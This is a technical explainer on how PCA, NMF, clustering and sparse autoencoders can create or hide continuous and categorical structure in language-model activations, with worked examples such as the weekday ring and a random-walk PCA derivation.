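# How the choice of decomposition method shapes findings about neural network representations

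## Activations, directions, and what "continuous" and "categorical" mean

Neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image classifiers, turn inputs into outputs through long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. One standard way interpretability researchers try to understand these lists is decomposition, which means writing each list as a weighted sum of simpler parts from a fixed set. Principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), clustering and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all do this in some form, but their results don't always agree. A concept can look like a smooth scale under one method and a set of separate categories under another, so it is unclear how much of that structure comes from the network and how much from the method.

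### From a sentence to a matrix

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of text. It receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) describes two blocks inside a layer: an attention block connects a token with the tokens around it, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) extracts features and information from the result. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*. In the models discussed here, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activation at "Monday" in "It was late on Monday" can contain information about "late".

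An activation of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, where *d* is in the thousands for current models. Researchers run the model on many inputs, save one activation from each, and stack them into a matrix with one row per input and *d* columns, which they then decompose.

Before decomposing activations, a researcher has already chosen which ones to use and whether to average them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used the activation at the weekday token in 140 sentences, made by putting each day of the week into 20 templates such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, averaged the activations of all the tokens in each sentence, then stacked the averages and subtracted the mean before decomposing. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry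 of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged over all prompts with the same correct answer, which reduced the week to seven points. Seven averages have gaps between them regardless of how the model represents the days, and a smooth curve through them is smooth because the researcher chose a smooth curve.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

One way to interpret an activation is to read each number separately. In some parts of a network, each number is the output of a single neuron, so this would work well if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that some neurons do, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a typical one that responds to city names,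 date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Later work has reopened the question of how hard neurons are to interpret. The stream of activations that runs from layer to layer poses a further problem because its axes are arbitrary. One could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, which would change the numbers in each position without changing what the model computes.

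So researchers look for *directions*, which are particular mixtures of all the numbers at once. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues write the general idea as a sum,

activation = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …,

where each *W* is the direction for one feature, meaning a property that the network represents, and each *x* is how strongly that feature is present. The claim that concepts are directions in this sense is the *linear representation hypothesis*.

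In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. They propose tying every claim to a named model, layer, feature and dataset, and one of their examples shows why the feature needs to be named. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, distinguished black from white stones with only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe distinguished "my" stones from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

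The versions also differ on whether concepts come in degrees, so accepting that concepts are directions does not commit someone to a view on this. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises a hidden state as a plain sum of concept vectors, which, taken literally, means that a concept is either in the sum or not. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), the hypothesis concerns a score for how far an activation reaches along the direction, and a higher score means that the input has more of the property.

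In *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. In this arrangement the features interfere with one another. The corners are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. The readings on the far corners are negative, and the toy network sets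 those to zero. The interference is tolerable as long as features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far the result carries over to real networks.

Superposition means that activations can have more parts worth looking for than they have columns. It also means that a direction estimated from limited examples may have other things mixed into it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises this concern even for linear concepts.

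Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. They still treated an activation as a sum of sparse pieces but dropped the assumption that every piece is one-dimensional. The weekday circle has since become the standard test case for whether such shapes are continuous, and the arguments over it show that people mean different things by "continuous".

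### Three claims under two words

One claim is about how the activations are distributed. The distribution is continuous if the plotted activations fill a line or curve without gaps, and categorical if they form clumps with empty space between them.

The claim may instead be about a single component of a decomposition, such as one direction. It then concerns how the component's value varies across inputs. That value may be graded, with many intermediate values, or close to on/off.

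The remaining claim is about the model's behavior. Researchers can test it by shifting an activation in small equal steps, running the rest of the model from each shifted activation, and checking whether the output changes smoothly or stays the same and then jumps.

None of these determines the others. A household thermostat behaves categorically, switching the heating on at 19 degrees, even though the distribution of temperatures is continuous and has no gap there. The reverse is also possible, since a ruler laid across two well-separated clumps of points can give a different reading for every point.

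### The seven days

Early evidence suggested that representations of the days of the week form clumps. Engels and colleagues described them as lying at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. They then tried to fill the gaps with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral 7B, the early version moved towards Sunday and the late one towards Tuesday, which they took as a sign that the circle can represent time continuously.

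Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of similar size, with 22 clock hours on each of the seven days. The points shifted again, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as far. The hour had its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekday ring. Adding clock hours therefore did not fill the gaps between days, though this test does not rule out other ways of filling them.

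Activations from ordinary web text are messier. In 32,799 short excerpts ending in a weekday, the scatter within each day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with a spacing of 0.90 between neighbouring days, and the groups overlap on a plot. But much of that scatter came from the preceding words, which shift all seven days in the same direction. When Gupta and colleagues swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter dropped to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared. Whether the distribution had gaps therefore depended on a subtraction made before any decomposition method was chosen.

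Two coordinates of the same activation can also behave differently. The same experiments also used prompts that hedge between two days ("Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves") and varied the hedging in five steps. As the prompt became less committed, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring, until at an even split its average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller. Its angle hardly changed. Once the prompt favoured the other day, most activations lined up with that day instead. Distance from the centre is therefore graded, while angle in the same plane is close to on/off. A researcher who reported only one of these coordinates could call the whole weekday representation continuous or categorical, although the label would be accurate only for that coordinate.

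Published results on behaviour seem to conflict. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week at layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved the activation along it in small steps. The model's answer changed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues built their curve in the same way but intervened at layer 2, and the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The same pattern appeared when they used the earlier study's prompts at layer 2. Their explanation is that a change made near the output affects the next-word probabilities almost directly, whereas an early change passes through many layers that can damp or amplify it. This seems plausible, and it means that whether the output changes smoothly depends on the layer where the activation is changed.

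The staircase is weaker evidence for seven discrete states than it looks, because part of it comes from the scores the model assigns to the weekday words, which are discrete anyway. Without those scores, the effect is smaller but still present. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding steps, so colour or temperature may not give the same result.

The seven clusters are also in calendar order. Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and in Wurgaft and colleagues' data the distance between two days along the activation curve has a correlation of 0.99 with the distance between the corresponding output distributions. The days form groups that lie along a continuum, so both "categorical" and "continuous" apply. Emotion is probably similar. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether emotions are a few distinct basic types or vary along continuous dimensions, such as how pleasant or intense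 a feeling is. Reichman and colleagues took the average activation for each labelled emotion and ranked those averages along the components they found, which puts the categories on a scale. This ranking can't show whether any activations fall between the labelled emotions, because the sentences used to find the components had been rewritten to express one emotion or another.

### What hangs on it for monitoring and steering

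Suppose a developer monitors a model for a property such as deception by computing a score from each activation and raising an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If the scores fall into two clumps, any threshold in the gap flags the same activations. If they spread out evenly, every threshold separates nearly identical cases, and a slight rewording can flip the result, so it would be better to report the score itself. Lee and colleagues caution that, in both situations, a successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

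Steering means changing an activation while the model runs, usually by adding a vector, to change the output. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as the basis of the technique, so steering's reliability depends on where the hypothesis holds. If the output changes in steps as the added vector grows, small vectors have no effect and then a slightly larger one produces the full effect. If the concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line moves the activation off it. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered in a straight line between two days, the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the outputs were further from what the model produces without steering.

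Misjudging the shape can also lead researchers to push activations in a direction that has little effect. If the weekday ring were a continuous clock, moving along it should make the model predict a later hour. Gupta and colleagues tried this with prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push along the early–late direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Even when a ring is real, the model may not use it to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, yet works out six months after August by adding 6 to 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

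### Four families of method

The shapes in these studies all came from procedures for simplifying the matrix, usually one of four kinds. PCA finds mutually perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the variation in the activations each one accounts for. NMF represents each activation as a sum of non-negative parts in non-negative amounts. Clustering sorts the activations into groups and represents each group by one typical point. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the few directions used can change from one input to the next.

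## What PCA, NMF, clustering and sparse autoencoders can return by construction

All four methods approximate the activation matrix *X* by a product of two other matrices:

*X* ≈ *ZD*.

Each row of *D* is a direction, also called an *atom*. Each row of *Z* is a *code*, which lists how much of each direction goes into one activation. Every method tries to find a *Z* and a *D* that keep the squared difference between *X* and *ZD* small, but the methods differ in what the two matrices may contain. Lee and Seung (2001) described PCA and vector quantisation, a form of clustering, in this way.

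Different sets of directions can fit the data equally well, so a good fit does not show which directions are right. Given any solution with *k* directions and an invertible *k* × *k* matrix *A*, replacing *Z* with *ZA*⁻¹ and *D* with *AD* can change the directions without changing the product or the fit. Only the constraints rule out most of these alternatives, and a researcher chooses the constraints before seeing a result.

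### The constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, wrote the four methods as one optimisation problem with interchangeable constraints. In slightly simplified form, they are:

| Method | Codes *Z* | Directions *D* |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | any values | unit length, all at right angles |
| NMF | no negative values | no negative values |
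| k-means clustering | a single 1 in each row, otherwise zeros | any points (they end up as group averages) |
| SAE | no negative values, mostly zeros | usually unit length, often more directions than *X* has columns |

PCA has the smallest squared error of any approximation with *k* directions. The usual measure of fit is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the approximation reproduces. Fel and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers. The relative error was 0.54–0.73 for PCA, 0.57–0.75 for NMF and 0.66–0.84 for k-means. The codes differed far more than the errors. The share of entries equal to zero was 95% for k-means, 44–68% for NMF and none for PCA. Two methods can therefore fit about equally well and still give very different descriptions of what an activation contains.

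The constraints also affect whether a code can vary smoothly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that PCA codes are a linear function of the activation, while NMF and k-means codes are not. If an activation changes smoothly, its PCA code does too, but its k-means code stays the same until the activation crosses a boundary between groups, and then it switches. So when a researcher reports that a component is on/off, this may be partly because the method can only return on/off components.

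The methods also differ in which activations they can rebuild. K-means can return only its *k* group averages. PCA can return any point in a flat subspace, including points with negative coordinates where the real activations have none. NMF and SAEs add up directions in non-negative amounts, so their reconstructions lie in a *cone*, a region that spreads out from the origin (or, for an SAE with a bias, from another fixed point). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with methods that treat concepts as points and rebuild each activation as a weighted average of a few of them, so the result must lie between those points.

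### Varieties of sparse autoencoder

An SAE does not search for the best code for each activation. It computes the code in one step,

*z* = *g*(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are learned and *g* sets most of the results to zero. One entry of the code, together with its atom, is a *latent*. The varieties differ mainly in *g* and in the penalty that keeps codes sparse. Three of them appear in Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of vectors that summarise satellite images.

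A ReLU SAE sets negative values in the code to zero and adds an L1 penalty to the training loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the code. The length of the atoms has to be limited because, as Lu and colleagues explain, training can otherwise shrink the codes towards zero and lengthen the atoms to compensate, which lowers the penalty without making the codes sparser. Benson and colleagues rescale every atom to length 1 before each training step. Even then, the L1 penalty shrinks the amounts. If a single atom should have amount *a*, squared error plus penalty is lowest at *a* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative, so weak features are set to zero and stronger ones come out too small.

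Researchers usually care about L0, the number of latents active on an input, averaged over inputs. L1 is a substitute that is easier to minimise, but Lu and colleagues note that it can leave more latents active than necessary. TopK SAEs control L0 directly by keeping the *k* largest values for each input and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK SAEs keep the *B* × *k* largest values across a batch of *B* inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs as long as it averages *k*. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so the code for an input no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

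A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold θ. Values above θ pass through unchanged and values below it become zero, so the latent cannot take a value between 0 and θ. A histogram of the latent's values therefore has a gap just above zero even if the underlying property varies continuously, so this gap is not evidence of categorical structure.

Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first part of the dictionary alone, as well as from the full dictionary. In Benson and colleagues' version, the first part was the first 205 of 1,024 atoms. This pushes broad, frequently useful patterns into the early atoms and leaves finer ones for the rest, so a hierarchy of broad and narrow atoms in a Matryoshka SAE is partly a product of the training loss.

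### A circle cut into categories

Suppose a concept is continuous, with activations (cos θ, sin θ) spread evenly around the unit circle. Their total variance is 1.

PCA returns two components with variance 1/2 each. The codes are cos θ and sin θ, which vary smoothly and reproduce every point exactly. PCA would return the same components and variances for just seven evenly spaced points on the circle, because it uses only the covariance matrix, which is identical in the two cases. The difference between a ring and seven points appears only in a plot of the codes.

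K-means with seven groups cuts the continuous circle into seven equal arcs and explains 93% of the variance. The positions of the cuts are arbitrary, since any rotation of them fits equally well. A researcher who already expected seven groups, such as days of the week, could easily mistake the result for confirmation.

For an SAE, let the dictionary have *m* evenly spaced atoms of length 1 and let only one be active at a time. Each point then uses the nearest atom, at an angle φ of at most π/*m*. The best amount of that atom is cos φ, and the part it misses has length sin φ. Averaging sin² φ over the arc gives the mean squared error:

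1/2 − *m* sin(2π/*m*) / (4π).

Because the total variance is 1, this is also the share of variance left unexplained. With 24 atoms, this share is below 1%, and each latent is active on an arc of only 15°. Covering a continuous shape with many latents is called *tiling*. Someone who looked at the latents one by one would see 24 narrow categories in data that have no categories.

With two atoms active, this subdivision is no longer necessary. Four atoms, pointing right, up, left and down, reproduce the circle exactly, because every point is a non-negative sum of two neighbours. (Three atoms would also do.) But the L1 penalty still favours a larger dictionary. If each point uses its two neighbouring atoms, the sum of its code averages tan(π/*m*) / (π/*m*), which falls as *m* grows:

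| Atoms on the circle | Mean squared error, one active | Mean L1 cost, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 |

The L1 penalty can approach 1 but not go below it, because unit-length atoms need coefficients with absolute values totaling at least 1 to reach a point at distance 1 from the origin. The penalty gets close to 1 when each data point has an atom pointing almost straight at it, which takes many atoms on a circle. Reconstruction is perfect in every row of the last column, so tiling lowers the loss only by reducing the penalty.

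A penalty on the number of active latents has a similar effect. Using two atoms from a dictionary of four gives no error, while using one from a dictionary of 24 gives an error of 0.006. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower total loss when the penalty per active latent exceeds 0.006.

These figures assume the best possible codes, which an actual SAE may not be able to compute. A ReLU encoder can compute the four-atom codes exactly, because each is a cosine with its negative part set to zero. It can only approximate the two-neighbour codes for 24 atoms, because they have a sharp peak at each atom. The example therefore shows in which direction the penalties push the solution, but not what an SAE would learn when trained on a real continuous concept.

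### Two groups that look like one cloud

The opposite error is also easy to produce. Suppose the activations have three coordinates. The first is very close to +1 for half of the points and very close to −1 for the other half. The other two are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 4. These data are categorical, with an empty gap between the two groups.

The coordinate that separates the two groups has variance 1, and the two Gaussian coordinates each have variance 4. PCA therefore puts the Gaussian coordinates first, and they account for 8/9, or 89%, of the total variance. A plot of the first two components shows a single round cloud with the two groups mixed. The third component separates the groups, and its histogram would have two spikes, but a researcher who keeps only enough components to explain 80% or 85% of the variance would discard it.

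K-means clustering does no better here, even though it looks for groups. It chooses the division that most reduces the squared error, and for an even split through the centre this reduction is the squared distance from the centre to each group's average. Separating the real groups reduces the error by 1² = 1. Cutting one of the Gaussian coordinates in half reduces it by 2.55, because the average of each half is about 1.6 from the centre. Two-group k-means therefore cuts a continuous axis and puts half of each real group on either side. It would separate the real groups only if they were more than about 1.6 from the centre, instead of 1.

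Using more groups does not quickly solve the problem. With four groups, the gain is 5.09 from splitting each of the two Gaussian coordinates in half, but only 3.55 from splitting one Gaussian coordinate in half and dividing the data at the real gap.

A sparse code could represent the groups well, with one latent for +1 and another for −1, if enough latents can be active at once. A TopK SAE whose six atoms point both ways along the three coordinates reproduces every point with *k* = 3. With *k* = 2 it drops the value closest to zero, which is the group value whenever both Gaussian values are further than 1 from zero. This happens for 38% of the points, which then have no active group latent even though they belong to a group as clearly as the others.

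Variation from the preceding words hid the weekday clusters in web text in a similar way.

### Centring, scaling, signs and the number of components

Researchers usually prepare the matrix before they decompose it. The preparation can change the answer as much as the choice of method.

*Centring* means subtracting the mean activation. PCA normally includes this step, because without it the leading direction may mostly point towards the mean. If the centre of the circle lay five radii from the origin, an uncentred decomposition would assign 98% of the sum of squares to the direction of the centre. But centring also removes whatever all the inputs share. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA can miss if it appears in every image of a dog, because it then adds nothing to the variance. K-means gives the same groups with or without centring, because it depends only on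 distances between points. An SAE usually learns its own centre as a bias.

*Scaling* changes which differences count as large. In the two-group example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives all three a variance of 1. Separating the real groups still reduces the within-cluster variance by 1, but splitting a Gaussian coordinate now reduces it by only 0.64, so k-means finds the real groups. PCA can't single out any direction, because all three variances are equal. Scaling helps k-means here because the groups differ along a single column of the matrix. In a network whose axes are arbitrary, they would usually differ across many columns. Whitening, which gives every principal component the same variance, would work in this example even if the groups differed across several columns, but with thousands of dimensions it also enlarges components that contain only noise.

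Scaling has no single convention. Benson and colleagues used one set of satellite vectors as released, with every vector already at length 1, and standardised each dimension of a second set. Setting every vector to length 1 removes all differences in magnitude, so a concept encoded only in the length of an activation would be lost.

NMF also can't reproduce the negative numbers that activations often contain, because it sums non-negative parts. Some researchers apply it only after a ReLU step, where no activation is negative. Others shift the data. Benson and colleagues subtracted each dimension's minimum over the sample, so that the lowest value became zero. Zero then means the lowest value observed rather than the absence of something, and a single extreme input can change that value. The shift also adds the same offset to every activation, which the parts have to account for.

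*Semi-NMF* avoids the shift by requiring only the codes to be non-negative and letting the directions have any sign. On the centred circle it needs three directions instead of PCA's two, because non-negative combinations of two directions can't cover the whole circle. Any three directions work if every gap between neighbouring directions is less than 180°. The method then reconstructs the circle exactly but leaves the directions largely undetermined.

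The number of components is also a choice, and its effects depend on the method. PCA solutions are nested, so asking for ten components instead of five leaves the first five unchanged. K-means and NMF compute a new solution for each number. In their comparison, Benson and colleagues kept the first *k* components from PCA but refitted NMF for every *k*. On the circle, increasing the number of k-means groups from seven to eight moves nearly all the boundaries. Because the researcher sets the number of groups, finding that many is not evidence that the categories exist.

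### When the answer is unique

A decomposition is more informative about the data when it is unique, meaning that no other solution satisfies the same constraints equally well. Solutions that differ only in the order or, usually, the scale of their components count as the same.

PCA determines each direction uniquely, except for its sign, when the variances along the components, known as eigenvalues, are all different. For the circle, the two eigenvalues are equal, so PCA determines the plane, but any two perpendicular axes within it are equally good. In real data the two values are never exactly equal, so PCA does return specific axes, but sampling noise determines where they point. Someone who interprets one axis of a weekday ring as "weekend versus midweek" may therefore be naming an arbitrary direction.

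K-means has no condition as simple. The arcs on the circle can start anywhere, and in the two-group example the cut can run at any angle through the plane of the two Gaussian coordinates.

Donoho and Stodden's classic *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003) treats NMF as a search for a cone that contains all the data and lies inside the region without negative coordinates. If every data value is strictly positive, there is room between the data and the edge of that region, so many cones fit. *Intersecting Faces* (2015) describes a related case in which every data point contains a positive amount of every part, so one can move the parts slightly and still enclose all the data.

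Donoho and Stodden prove that NMF has a unique solution for images built from non-negative parts if two further conditions hold. Each part must have at least one pixel that no other part uses, which they call separability, and the data must contain every combination of parts. They tested this on 256 drawings of a swimmer with four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the swimmer's torso, which was the same in every image, contaminated several of them. Shifting activations to make them non-negative may well have the same effect, because it also adds a constant to every row.

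In the circle example, the size of the shift determines whether two-part NMF has a unique answer. Adding 1 to both coordinates makes the circle just touch both axes, and the unique answer has those axes as its parts. Adding 2 moves the circle away from the axes, so each part can point anywhere within about 24° of its axis and the reconstruction is still exact. Subtracting the minimum always makes the data touch zero in every column, but with many columns that doesn't guarantee a unique answer. When there are *d* parts and *d* columns, Donoho and Stodden's proof requires *d* − 1 linearly independent data points on each face of the non-negative region, and subtracting the minimum guarantees only one.

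Later work also uses "separability" for a condition on the codes, which requires each part to appear alone in at least one data point. *Fast Conical Hull Algorithms for Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2012) calls these points anchors. Finding the parts then only requires finding the anchors, and *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) gives an efficient algorithm for this case. Non-negativity does not imply this condition, so it is an extra assumption. In the circle shifted by 2, the two outermost points as seen from the origin can serve as anchors, yet the axes also give a valid NMF. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) uses a weaker requirement, that the codes be "sufficiently scattered", which roughly means that they spread far enough towards the edges of the non-negative region but need not include pure examples. To rely on either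 condition for activations, a researcher would need some reason to believe that the sample contains the inputs it requires.

A sparse dictionary gives each activation a unique code only if its atoms are different enough from one another. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, state this condition in terms of the *spark*, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Suppose every activation is a combination of at most *s* atoms. If two different codes produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*s* atoms that adds up to zero. A spark above 2*s* rules this out. For the dictionary to be unique too, they also assume that every set of *s* atoms occurs together in the data, in freely varying amounts.

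The spark is hard to compute for a large dictionary. *Incoherence*, which means that no two atoms are close to parallel, is a stricter condition but easier to check. If the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms is below 1/(2*s* − 1), the spark is large enough. With 16 active atoms, the limit is 1/31, or about 0.03.

Tiling fails both tests. Neighbouring atoms in the 24-atom circle have a cosine of 0.97. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, but a code with two active atoms needs a spark above 4. This is why dictionaries of 4, 8 and 24 atoms could all reproduce the circle without error.

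Squires and Ravikumar point out that the usual SAE model lacks this guarantee because it doesn't enforce a minimum spark, although one can check a dictionary's spark after training. The guarantee also assumes exactly sparse, noiseless data and unlimited examples. SAEs can therefore return different dictionaries when training starts from different random values. Even a unique dictionary could still be wrong, because it is unique only under the assumption that activations are sums of a few atoms, which may be false.

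### The shape of concept behind each encoder

The conditions above concern the dictionary and the data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE's encoder also builds in an assumption about the shape of the region a concept occupies.

Their argument starts from the function *g*, which in many SAEs maps its input to the nearest point in a permitted set. For ReLU, this is the set of vectors without negative entries. TopK further restricts the set to vectors with at most *k* nonzero entries. JumpReLU combines the ReLU step with an on/off switch, which maps its input to the nearest corner of a cube.

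The permitted set determines each latent's *receptive field*, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is a *half-space*, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A TopK latent must also have one of the k largest values among the latents, so its receptive field is a union of pyramids, and whether it is active depends mainly on the angle of the activation.

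A latent that is active for only one concept must have a receptive field that contains that concept and excludes all others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can have such a latent only if a flat boundary can separate the concept from the rest. For TopK SAEs, the concepts must differ in angle and span about the same number of dimensions, because every input gets exactly *k* latents. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an SAE partly determines which concepts a researcher can see.

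The circle satisfies the ReLU condition well. A straight line can cut off any arc, and moving the line outwards makes the arc shorter, so a ReLU latent can become a narrow tile. Within the plane of the ring, a ReLU latent can't isolate the centre, because any half-plane that contains the centre also contains at least half of the ring. The prompts that hedged between two weekdays moved activations towards the centre, so no single ReLU latent in that plane could mark "undecided between days" without also being active for some of the days.

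Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument on artificial two-dimensional data. They placed six round clusters at 60° intervals, alternately at distance 1 and distance 3 from the origin. Each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so no straight line can separate it from the other clusters. They scored each latent as a detector of a cluster using F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the latent's activations that fall on the cluster with the share of the cluster's points that activate the latent. As predicted, ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 for an outer cluster but did not exceed 0.5 for an inner one.

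The TopK result supports the theory less well. All six clusters have different angles, which should suit TopK, but its latents did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster. The researchers suggest that this is due to variation between latents, since the best TopK latent captured the outer cluster well. Even so, using an encoder that suited the data was not enough to make the latents specialise.

The assumption about dimensions mattered in another test, on five clusters in a 128-dimensional space that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions. The other encoders used more latents for the more complex clusters and stayed above 80% for nearly all of them across a range of settings. With a fixed *k*, a TopK SAE either reconstructs complex concepts badly or allows more latents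 than simple ones need.

These tests measure two kinds of failure. In the 128-dimensional experiment, the code was missing information about the activation. In the two-dimensional experiment, no single latent corresponded to the inner cluster, although several ReLU latents together can describe a position inside the triangle. The argument therefore applies most strongly to researchers who interpret latents one at a time, and much less to those who read them in groups. The two-dimensional result also depends on preprocessing. If the researchers had scaled every point to length 1, all six clusters would have been on one circle, where a line can separate each one from the rest.

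Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE with different assumptions. It measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned reference points and turns the distances into non-negative amounts that add up to 1. Its best latents scored 1 on both inner and outer clusters. They then compared the encoders on a small language model they had trained on an artificial grammar, and on DINOv2, an image model. In the language model, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while those of ReLU and JumpReLU did less well. SpaDE used settings from the earlier artificial data, while the other SAEs used the best settings found in a search, so the comparison didn't favor SpaDE. In DINOv2, SpaDE's latents again best matched single image classes, a few of them perfectly.

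Image classes and parts of speech are convenient cases because each image or word belongs to only one category. Hindupur and colleagues restricted their study to such mutually exclusive concepts. Clusters are a less realistic model of features in superposition, which can be present together.

SpaDE has its own bias, towards concepts that are compact and far apart. In the two-dimensional data, its codes split one of the six clusters into two. Hindupur and colleagues warn that its latents can become too specialised if the codes are very sparse. On a continuous circle, latents that respond to distance from a reference point would probably also divide it into tiles.

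## Results on artificial data with a known structure

Calculations on ideal circles and clusters show what each method favours, but trained methods and noisy data may behave differently. Nobody can check a method's answer on real activations, so researchers also test the methods on artificial data whose structure they know. In some tests they leave a shape out of the data to see whether a method returns it anyway, and in others they include known features to see whether a method finds them.

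### Sine waves from a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that PCA gives clean sine waves when applied to the positions of a random walk in a space with thousands of dimensions. The walk starts at the origin and takes *n* independent random steps, so its path has no repeating pattern and no favoured direction.

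Their proof uses a property of large banded matrices, but a little calculus gives the same result. Let the average squared length of a step be 1. In so many dimensions, two independent steps are almost perpendicular, so their inner product is close to zero. The position after *t* steps is the sum of the first *t* steps. The inner product of the positions at times *s* and *t* is therefore about the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of *s* and *t*.

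The PCA codes for one component, read in order of time, form a curve *u*(*t*). This curve is an eigenvector of the table of inner products, so for large *n*

λ*u*(*t*) = ∫₀ⁿ min(*s*, *t*) *u*(*s*) d*s* − constant,

where the constant comes from subtracting the mean. Differentiating once gives λ*u*′(*t*) = ∫ₜⁿ *u*(*s*) d*s*, the total of the codes still to come. Differentiating again gives λ*u*″(*t*) = −*u*(*t*), and only sine waves satisfy this equation for a positive λ. The slope is zero at the end of the walk, where no codes remain to be added up. It is also zero at the start, because centred codes sum to zero. The waves that fit are

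*u*(*t*) = cos(π*kt*/*n*), with λ = *n*²/(π²*k*²), for *k* = 1, 2, 3, …

The variance of component *k* therefore falls as 1/*k*². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, component *k* accounts for 6/(π²*k*²) of the total variance, which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

Plotting the first two components gives an arch. If θ = π*t*/*n*, the plot shows cos θ against cos 2θ, and cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so the points lie on a parabola. Other pairs of components give more complicated loops. All of these plots are Lissajous curves, which two sine waves trace when one sets the horizontal position and the other the vertical. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched the predicted curves. The steps can have any distribution with zero mean and finite variance, as long as they spread over many more dimensions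 than there are steps.

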